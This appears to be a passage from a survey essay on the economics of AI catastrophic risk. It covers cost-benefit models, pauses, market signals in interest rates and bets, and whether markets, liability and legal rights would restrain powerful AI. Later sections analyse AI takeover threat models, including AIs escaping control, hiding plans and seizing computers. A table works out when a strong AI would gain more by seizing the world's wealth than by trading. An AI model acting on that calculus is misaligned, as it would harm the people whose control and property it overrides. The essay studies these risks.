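| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Every row except the last leaves out people who are not yet born. Jones then ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk, the effectiveness of spending to reduce it, and the value of life. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

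The Covid comparison supports smaller sums than the rest of the paper. Giving up 4 percent of GDP in response to a risk of 0.3 percent is about 13 percent of a year's GDP for each percentage point of risk, or 1.3 percent a year if spread over a decade. The $10 million figure implies about nine times as much. Some of the gap arises because Covid mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose. Jones also doubts that 4 percent was the right amount.

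Nobody knows what trillions of dollars of safety research would achieve, so the share of simulation runs with zero spending mostly reflects the ranges Jones chose. A government also has to pick one budget before it knows which run's assumptions are correct, and the best single budget need not equal the average of the best budgets for each run. The argument for spending 1 percent is much stronger than the argument for 8 or 16 percent, because it holds under more pessimistic assumptions about what the money can buy.

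Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. They consider futures ranging from abundance to extinction and find that a typical person would rationally devote substantial resources to reducing the risk. In some cases, that person would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

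Shulman and Thornley think governments should rely on this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of longtermism. They argue that longtermism would require people today to make extreme sacrifices, which a democratic government cannot impose. They also argue that standard methods justify spending much more than governments do now.

### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

Jones's first model assumes that a world without AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who works at the investment firm Situational Awareness, start from a world that already has nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. They distinguish state risk, which comes from having a dangerous technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new one.

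Faster progress reduces state risk if a safer stage lies ahead. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 100 years and carries a 0.5 percent risk of extinction each year. The total risk is 39 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to 22 percent. If technology stops halfway through, the danger never ends and extinction becomes certain in the long run.

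Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect a safer stage. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more income for safety. Risk then follows what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later falling, as some kinds of pollution have in countries that grew rich. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise people value extra consumption too much for risk to fall fast enough.

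In their simulation, the extinction risk is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall around 2050. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving for good, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

The argument is weaker for transition risk. If each discovery is a separate gamble, as in Jones's model, making discoveries faster does not change the total risk, though stopping permanently would. If running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them in sequence, speed can increase the total risk. Speed can also increase state risk when technology outruns safeguards that improve on a fixed schedule. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero.

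According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model tied risk to how much people consume, even though technology makes the worst risks possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now tie risk to technology and believe this answers him. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually positive and "may easily be high".

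This is a good argument against halting all technological progress, but it has little bearing on slowing AI while safety research and medicine continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves support targeted safety measures that slow general progress only a little. In their simulation, rising wealth also takes decades to make people more cautious, which is too late if dangerous AI arrives within a few years.

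### Pausing to make AI safer

Houlden adds the option of a pause to Jones's model, assuming that AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly extinction risk. He considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause makes society better off only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. In his other cases, the loss from delaying growth outweighs the benefit of the extra safety.

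He then looks for the best pause length if each year of waiting lowers the annual risk by 10 or 20 percent. At the 10 percent rate, a five-year pause reduces the risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a thirteen-year pause reduces it to 0.27 percent. Longtermists should generally pause for longer, because delayed growth loses less of its value at a low discount rate. Houlden originally found that a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low.

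In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind this result. The program had stopped at a local optimum, a choice that is better than its neighbors but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is best in more cases. A short pause can be worse than none because it delays growth without making AI much safer, while a pause of several years is better than either. The six-month results therefore do not show that pausing is a bad idea.

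A pause can also be useful even if it only reveals how dangerous AI is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, and Jones summarizes their finding as a case for delaying adoption of a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are irreversible.

Suppose an AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 12 percent risk of extinction. The average risk is 6 percent, so a society with γ at 2 should refuse the AI if it offers only 10 percent growth. If the society can find out which kind of AI it has by waiting five years, it has a 50 percent chance of enjoying the growth safely.

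The value of waiting depends on being able to learn without taking the full risk. Limited use can show how often an AI gives bad medical advice, but it may show much less about whether a far more capable successor would try to escape human control.

### One planner, one risk

All these models have a single planner who weighs everyone's gains against everyone's losses. Extinction would affect everyone, but the income gains may go mostly to a few people. If the owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, g is close to zero for most workers. Under Jones's rule, a worker whose income does not grow should reject any extinction risk unless AI also lengthens life.

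No single planner decides how fast AI develops. Leigh argues that a country that makes AI safer pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Future people, who have the most to lose, cannot vote or pay for protection. In the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter raised a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's early draft, arguing that wealth alone would not make governments cautious because those that fear conquest may still build dangerous technology.

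The models also differ in how much they assume about the danger. Jones's simple model treats it as known and constant, and both assumptions matter. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, so the average is still 1 percent. If society must choose T, the number of years it uses the AI, in advance and utility is logarithmic, it should never switch the AI off, even though that means accepting a 50 percent chance of extinction, because utility grows without limit if the AI turns out to be safe. With γ at 2, the best T rises only from 4.5 to about 5 years.

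A danger that grows as AI improves instead shortens the best period of use. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year and becomes 5 percent larger each year (1.05 percent, then 1.10 percent, and so on), the best period under logarithmic utility falls from 40 years to about eight.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the changing danger from AI laboratories, separating the danger of operating today's system from the danger of training a stronger one. Slowing development prolongs the first danger and reduces the second only if the laboratory uses the extra time for safety research. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection such research provides.

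In Gan's numerical scenario, humanity has a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI if development runs at full speed for 18 months. The laboratory could instead devote all its computing power to safety first and then follow its original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its capacity to follow that path, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet its safety and delay limits, the risk falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

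With γ at 2, an 8 percent risk would still be too high by Jones's table for growth alone, but not for growth with doubled lifespans. A 75 percent risk would be unacceptable in both cases. Gan took the 75 percent figure from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it from data. Other economists have looked for evidence of the danger in market prices, including interest rates.

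## What interest rates, options and bets say about catastrophe

Jones assumed the extinction risks in his first model, and Gan took his from a group of forecasters. Many libertarian and neoclassical economists distrust such numbers because people lose nothing by giving a wrong one. They prefer to look at what people do with their money, since a wrong bet loses money, and someone who knows better than the market can profit by trading, which pushes the price in the right direction. The strong version of this view is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information.

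### Cowen's put options

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. A put whose strike is far below today's price is called "far out of the money". Such a put is cheap and usually expires worthless, but it pays many times its cost in a crash.

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Cowen challenged people who fear AI to buy such puts on the stock market. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and keeping the rest of their money in ordinary investments. He argues that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of great alarm in which the puts would pay off before everyone died. Few of the worriers buy them, and Cowen suspects that deep down they do not expect things to go so badly. He thinks bets on a fall "reveal your true soul" because ordinary investments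 earn a normal return even for someone who is wrong about AI.

Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but has some chance of killing everyone. Betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Some recommend out-of-the-money call options, which pay off if the market rises steeply. He finds it a little embarrassing for them that their view is so hard to distinguish from optimism. It is also a problem for Cowen's test, because if worried people and optimists hold the same investments, we can't tell from their portfolios who fears extinction.

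Cowen's plan can still work if a boom comes before the crash. Suppose a stock index triples from 100 to 300 and then crashes to 60. An old put with a strike of 60 pays nothing, but someone who buys new puts every year can raise the strike as the market rises.

A better objection is that a catastrophe may come without warning. Suppose the index stands at 100, a one-year put with a strike of 60 costs $1, and ordinary crashes return 50 cents of that on average. If AI causes a crash to 20, the put pays $40. Suppose also that someone sees a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year. If every catastrophe began with such a crash, the put would return $1.30 on average (0.50 + 0.02 × 40). If half of them did, it would return 90 cents, and if only a tenth did, 58 cents. So two people who see the same risk of extinction can disagree about whether the put is worth $1, because they expect different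 amounts of warning. Someone who expects to get back 90 cents might still buy it, as homeowners buy fire insurance, because money is more useful after a crash, though no payout is useful after extinction.

Cowen had already answered people who expect no warning. Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* describes a debate in Berkeley where several of them insisted that the end would come as a complete surprise because AI would be so good at deception. Cowen replied that if markets never fall in advance, then no future evidence or argument will persuade even a few more investors, which is an odd thing to predict about one's own view. His reply works well against someone who expects evidence to accumulate for twenty years, but it is weaker against a forecast of catastrophe within a few years, or of an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Investors who came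 to share the worriers' view might also expect a boom before the catastrophe and keep buying stocks.

### Caplan's bets

Bryan Caplan bets against the end of the world by paying the other side first, because they could not collect after winning. He made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will kill everyone. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announces a second one, with Greg Colburn. Caplan has paid Colburn $250, and Colburn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. The first bet also doubles Caplan's money by that date, but over about twelve years instead of less than four.

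Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Caplan would therefore win even if AI had taken permanent control of the surviving humans, which is also an existential catastrophe.

These look like bets at even odds, but the pessimist has the use of the money for years, which makes the terms more attractive. If the pessimist discounts future money at a rate of d a year and the bet lasts n years, the pessimist breaks even when the chance of the world ending is

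1 − (1 + d)^n / 2

| Pessimist's yearly discount rate | Break-even chance, 2017 bet (12 years) | Break-even chance, 2026 bet (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 29% | 44% |
| 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | None needed | 27% |

Someone impatient enough would have gained from the 2017 terms even if they did not fear AI. So an outsider who does not know how impatient Yudkowsky and Colburn are cannot use the bets to work out the probabilities they assign to catastrophe.

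A bigger problem is that nobody repays a bank loan after extinction either. Colburn's terms amount to a real interest rate of at least 19 percent a year, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 5 percent should do that instead, however likely extinction is. Colburn may have wanted to show publicly that he is sincere, which is a good reason to bet $250 but not a house. Caplan's main risk is that Colburn will not pay.

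Caplan also says that anyone who took AI pessimism seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years, yet he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be doing so.

### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

If many people did borrow for that reason, interest rates would rise. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a market test based on this idea in January 2023. In *AGI and the EMH*, they argue that either a boom or a catastrophe would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

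Someone who lends a dollar today gets back 1 + r dollars next year. The interest rate r has to compensate the lender for three things. The lender is impatient, at a rate of ρ a year. Humanity may be extinct by next year, with probability δ. And if incomes grow by g, an extra dollar will matter less, by about γ times g, where γ is the risk aversion from Jones's models. The interest rate is therefore about ρ + δ + γg.

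Uncertainty works in the other direction, because people save more when they might end up poor. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, subtract a term for this that depends on V, the variance of growth. In the notation used here, their formula is approximately

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²V

The table sets impatience at 1 percent and leaves out uncertainty.

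| | Real interest rate, γ = 1 | Real interest rate, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3% | 5% |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 31% | 61% |
| 2% growth, 10% yearly extinction risk | 13% | 15% |

Real interest rates in the data Chow and colleagues used had never exceeded 5 percent, and the American 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in the next 30 to 50 years or investors are badly wrong. If investors are wrong, anyone who knows better can borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise.

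By March 2026 the 30-year rate had reached 2.75 percent. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin calls this the highest level in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks the test mainly rules out extreme growth in the near term, since even 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centers, which probably raises rates.

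The figures in the table assume that everyone is certain about what is coming. If people are uncertain, the effect on interest rates is much smaller. Lenders who see a 10 percent chance that humanity will be extinct within 30 years will pay 10 percent less for a bond that repays them in 30 years. Spread over 30 years, that discount adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yearly rate. A 50 percent chance adds 2.3 points. The chance of a boom has almost the same effect, because twenty years of 30 percent growth would make people about 190 times richer, and the repayment would matter little to them.

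Other forces easily hide a change of 0.35 points. The 30-year rate rose by more than 1.6 points between March and December 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. So interest rates cannot show whether investors put the risk at zero or at 10 percent, the higher of the two median estimates from AI researchers that Jones cites. They are better evidence about extreme views. If investors saw a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years, the ten-year rate should be about 7 points higher than otherwise, and there has been no rise close to that size.

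The formula can also test Caplan's remark about borrowing. Take someone with 40 years to plan for, a γ of 2, 1 percent impatience and access to loans at a real rate of 2.75 percent. If they come to believe in a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, they should spend about 18 percent more today, and much of that could come from saving less. At a yearly risk of 10 percent, they should roughly double their spending today, which for most people would mean heavy borrowing. So Caplan's remark holds for people who expect extinction within a few years, but not for people with more moderate fears.

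Chow and colleagues find that real interest rates tend to rise with expected growth across many countries. They find essentially no evidence on how rates respond to extinction risk, so the extinction half of their argument is only theoretical.

Expected growth does not always raise interest rates. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth also brings better and entirely new goods. If a dollar will buy something far more desirable in ten years, people may save more, and rates could fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. They say the same could happen if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbors'. But the expectation of extinction would still raise rates in both cases, so if these exceptions are important, interest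 rates become a cleaner measure of fear of extinction.

### What bonds did when new models came out

Another approach is to look at how interest rates move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If better AI made either a boom or a catastrophe more likely, yields on long-term government bonds (the interest that buyers earn at current prices) should have risen. They fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

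Thirty events is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that movements this extreme would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. With a window of 30 days, the figure is 13 percent, too high to rule out luck.

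They also used the forecasting site Metaculus to check whether each release was good or bad news for AI progress. Around the time of 17 releases, forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier, and yields fell clearly. Around the time of the other 13, forecasters moved the date later, and yields showed no clear change.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that the change in yields around AI model releases depends heavily on which models are included. Of the 47 releases he studied, 23 were of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the average across all releases was close to zero. Since open and closed models use similar technology, investors may be reacting to who will profit from it, or the pattern may have nothing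 to do with AI.

If the fall is real, it could have several explanations, and the formula that Chow and colleagues use allows two simple ones. The first is that investors may have come to expect less growth. With γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. This would mean that investors repeatedly took faster AI progress as bad news for living standards.

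Alternatively, investors may have come to see extreme outcomes as less likely. Each release would then have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points in total. Extreme outcomes here include both extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters, because a bond would be worthless to its owner in either case. So even if this explanation were right, it would not show whether investors had come to expect extinction less or extreme wealth less.

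The total is also hard to believe. A probability can fall by 2.93 points only if it starts at 2.93 percent or higher, but the 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Impatience and growth would then have to contribute a negative amount to the rate, unless uncertainty was holding it down a great deal.

Andrews and Farboodi have evidence that a change in the chance of extremes cannot be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds equally worthless, so if only its probability changed, the prices of both should move in proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds gained more around the releases, possibly because investors came to expect lower inflation.

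A third explanation is that the bonds became safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth raises the government's tax revenue much more than its spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points. They were responding to an earlier version of the study, which covered 17 releases and found that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. By their estimate, only about a hundredth of a point of extra growth per release would explain that fall, which is far more plausible than a collapse in growth hopes. But if investors thought the government had become safer, insurance against its default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong sign of that. Congress could also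 give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s.

People may also be saving more as a precaution. According to PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, around half of the fall in yields came from a lower term premium, the extra return that investors require for holding long-term bonds. That fits either greater demand for safe assets or healthier public finances.

Because the same pattern has so many possible explanations, it has produced opposite headlines. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No", because the fall in yields seemed to mean lower expectations of growth or catastrophe. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection to AI. Both statements fit the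 data, but the first is about which way beliefs moved and the second is about whether investors care at all.

### Two models with opposite predictions

The economist Caleb Maresca has built one model in which the prospect of transformative AI raises interest rates sharply and another in which it lowers them to almost zero.

The first paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), assumes that AI will one day replace all workers and that their wages will go to whoever controls the AI. In the main version, a household that is 10 percent richer when this happens gets 10 percent more AI labor, so every household tries to save more than the others. Nobody gets ahead, because they all do the same. But lending money now means giving up a chance to own more capital when the AI arrives, so lenders demand a high return. One-year interest rates rise to between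 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. Households also initially save about 80 percent of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

The second model separates people who own stocks from people who live on wages. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca's explanation that workers without access to risky investments save "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They buy safe assets, which drives down the interest rate on those assets. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), this rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, and the return on stocks above that rate rises from 6 to over 20 percent.

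Chow and colleagues argued that inequality would make little difference because prices mostly reflect the wishes of wealthy investors, who would want to spend early if they expected to become far richer. The second model shows that this argument can fail if the rich hold stocks and worried workers hold bonds, because bond yields then reflect the workers' fears about their jobs.

Maresca says that the two papers mark the ends of the theoretically possible range. Because that range is so wide, one can infer little about expected growth from an interest rate without also knowing who owns what. The first model's 16 percent rate comes from competition for wealth, but a reader could mistake it for a sign that people fear extinction, which the model leaves out.

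Stock prices are also hard to interpret. Extinction risk should lower them. Faster growth could raise profits, but it could also raise the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. Chen (2026) adds in *Hedging the Singularity* that people who fear losing their livelihoods to AI may buy AI stocks as insurance, in which case high prices could partly reflect that fear.

### Who would correct a wrong price

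Efficient markets depend on people who profit from other people's mistakes. If investors underestimate a coming shortage of tin, a trader who knows better can buy tin and profit when the shortage arrives. A trader who knows that investors underestimate the risk of extinction has no such reward. A bet against long-term bonds pays off only if rates rise while there is still time to spend the money, for instance because other investors become alarmed too. Chow and colleagues estimate that if the market is wrong, there is easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone, but a trader who is right about the danger could still earn none of it.

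Mistakes about growth are easier to profit from than mistakes about extinction, because people would be alive to enjoy the boom. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence against a boom in the near future than against extinction. But people like Chivers expect a boom first, so if no boom is coming soon, the catastrophe they fear is probably further away too.

Hayek's argument for trusting prices also fits this case badly. Judging whether an AI will escape human control takes scientific expertise more than local knowledge, and few bond traders have that expertise. Many of those who do work at AI companies or invest in them. Halperin notes that they are committing tens of billions of dollars and their careers to the belief that another industrial revolution is coming soon. Economists who judge beliefs by what people do with their money should count these commitments too, though the commitments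 are better evidence of expected profits than of extinction risk.

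## Whether competition and property rights would contain powerful AI

Interest rates are weak evidence about whether AIs could take control from people. Many libertarians doubt that AIs could, because markets and courts already restrain companies whose goals conflict with other people's. Customers can leave, rivals can offer something better, and victims can sue. If the same institutions worked on powerful AIs, people could live alongside machines whose goals differ from their own.

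### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether one AI could suddenly outgrow all its competitors, a scenario they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expected such a jump to happen at some point. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that "fast" means "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hanson expected many firms to build on one another's inventions over a much longer time.

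Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them this way in secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without taking over anything. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

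He also listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. Secrecy helps the leader, while shared standards and leaked information help everyone else catch up. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson counts only three occasions in the last few million years when growth suddenly became much faster and stayed that way: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains spread more evenly each time. He calls this evidence useful but weak.

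Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to speed up their own improvement. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. An AI that redesigns itself would use the better design for the next redesign. It might also seize badly protected computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson did not see why AIs would benefit more from past success than human teams with good tools would. Yudkowsky thought little of arguing from precedent, which he called "reference class tennis", because everyone has a different favorite precedent.

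AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected. Several companies have released comparable models within months of each other, and they built them in enormous data centers rather than on a single obscure machine. But people did most of that research, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when AIs do it.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives figures for a rival three months behind. Three months after AI takes over the research, the rival's software is about two-thirds as good as the leader's, and after 17 months it is only one-eleventh as good. If the rival can copy the leader's discoveries within a month, its software is still a third as good at that point, so Hanson's argument depends heavily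 on leaks.

Rivalry between AIs also protects people only if some of the strong AIs side with people. Companies that compete fiercely for customers can still lobby together for the same law, and rival AIs might likewise agree to share what they take from people.

### Suing for near misses

Hanson does not expect AIs to share human values, and in 2009 he argued that people should care more about whether robots obey the law. He has since compared fear of AI with older fears of immigrants and of the next generation, who also have goals of their own. In *AI risk, again* (2023), written as ChatGPT prompted calls to slow AI down, he still expects many organizations to supply AIs, with competition and law pushing them toward acceptable behavior.

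*Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* illustrates the idea with a household robot that should put a knife in the dishwasher but stabs its owner instead. The family sues the manufacturer and buys another brand next time, so manufacturers have a reason to build safer robots. The article notes that this depends on AIs following the legal order rather than bypassing or destroying it.

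Hanson accepts that nobody can sue after extinction, but he thinks that for every such catastrophe there would be many near misses, in which an AI fails to hide its plans or to seize control. If courts imposed high damages for near misses, and higher damages the closer the miss, companies would also have a reason to prevent extinction. In episode 28 of the podcast AXRP (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil describes his similar proposal to let people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

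The damages would have to be enormous. American agencies value a life at $10 million, which makes 8 billion lives worth $80 quadrillion. For a company to face the full expected cost of extinction, the damages for each near miss must equal that sum divided by the number of near misses per extinction. If there are 1,000 near misses per extinction, the company owes $80 trillion for each near miss. A company that can pay at most $1 trillion would face the full cost only if there were at least 80,000 near misses per extinction. Even at $1 million per life, there would have to be at least 8,000.

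Insurers can't pay such sums either. Trout (2024) notes that governments have traditionally been the insurers of last resort for risks that private insurers won't cover, such as terrorism and nuclear accidents, though none of these threatened extinction. Trout also warns that companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Similarly, in Chen and Hua's economic model, well-designed liability gives AI companies the right incentives for ordinary harms but not for research on preventing extreme ones, where regulation can work better.

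Strict liability could also be less libertarian than it sounds. Bayesian Investor initially classified Hanson's version, in *Foom Liability* (2023), as a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence.

### Cowen's argument from uncertainty

Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone can forecast such dangers. In the EconTalk episode he introduces in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that people who fear extinction are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. He makes this case most fully in an essay from the same year, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*.

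Cowen writes that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to, and that the same is true of AI. He argues that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" and that every specific future, including extinction, is a distant possibility. He also distrusts long arguments for doom, because it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how a transformed one would work, so people get more pessimistic the longer they talk about the future.

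The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax. He considers three ways to rescue Cowen's argument:

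- Inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the risk must be low. Alexander answers that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests a very high risk.
- Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1 percent. But one can make that number as small as one likes by listing more outcomes.
- Without proof of danger, we should assume there is none. Alexander recalls that doctors reasoned this way about whether the new coronavirus could spread between people.

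Alexander himself put the chance that AI causes extinction at 33 percent. He is right that uncertainty doesn't imply safety, but ignorance alone doesn't support any particular probability, high or low. He says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50 percent. By that rule, someone who knows nothing about AI would give a 50 percent chance each to extinction, universal wealth and little change, which adds up to 150 percent.

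Cowen's essay contains a second argument, which Alexander mostly does not address. Cowen thinks that Americans have lived through an unusually calm period that is ending whatever they do, so they can't choose to keep things as they are. If America held back, China might build the technology first, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. This argument could justify going ahead even if the risk were substantial. But it relies on predictions about politics, and Cowen also predicts that AI's benefits will considerably outweigh its harms. A radical agnostic should not be confident in either kind of prediction. Cowen's historical examples are also biased, because no one would have survived to look back on an invention that killed everyone.

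By 2026 Cowen was more certain than ever that AI would keep advancing. In The Free Press, he writes that "not much" could stop or significantly slow it. The AI-focused hedge fund Situational Awareness lost $35 billion in two weeks in July, but he compares such losses to the dot-com crash, which Amazon and Google survived. In an interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he also said he has "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world.

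His 2026 monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*, is less reassuring for economists. Its last chapter predicts that marginalism will dwindle. Marginalism explains choices by the value of one more unit of something. Menger and others introduced it in the 1870s, and it underlies the neoclassical theory of wages. Cowen points out that the builders of language models mostly ignored linguists and philosophers, yet ended up with far better models of language than almost anyone had expected. The New Savanna blog post *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) discusses the chapter and objects that a model nobody understands does not explain how language works.

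If Cowen is right, economists should also trust their reassurances about AI less. The claims that competition will erode any firm's lead and that people will always have something to sell come from the same kind of intuition. Giving up these claims would remove one reason to dismiss an AI takeover, though it would not make a takeover more likely.

### When seizure pays better than trade

The argument from comparative advantage and Hanson's view that law would restrain AIs both assume that AIs, or the people who own them, gain more by trading than by seizing what others own.

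Suppose an AI can either trade peacefully and end up with a certain share of the world's wealth, or try to take everything. A takeover attempt destroys a fifth of all wealth, and if it fails, the AI gets nothing. The table shows how large a share the AI must expect from trade to prefer peace. The last column assumes that extra wealth matters less to the AI the more it already has (its satisfaction is the square root of its wealth).

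| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Share needed if every dollar counts equally | Share needed if extra wealth matters less |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 72% | 65% |

A weak AI has good reason to trade, but one that would almost certainly win a conflict has a reason to keep the peace only if it already expects to own most of the world. The same is true of a company or government that controls such an AI, so making the AI perfectly obedient does not remove the problem.

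The value of human labor would not give a strong AI enough reason to stay peaceful, because a worker is worth no more to it than the computing power that could do the same job. People would still own land, power stations and data centers, but an AI could take these instead of buying them. It might still stay peaceful because its training made it care about people or the law, but that would be a success of engineering rather than of markets.

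### Legal rights for AIs

Under current law an AI can't own anything, so it gets nothing from peaceful trade, and even a small chance of a successful takeover could look attractive to it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Salib says in episode 44 of AXRP (2025) that treating AIs as property probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

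They describe the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Suppose humans and AIs each get 3 if both stay peaceful. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Humans do better by attacking if the AIs are peaceful (4 instead of 3) and also if the AIs attack (1 instead of 0). The AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had under peace.

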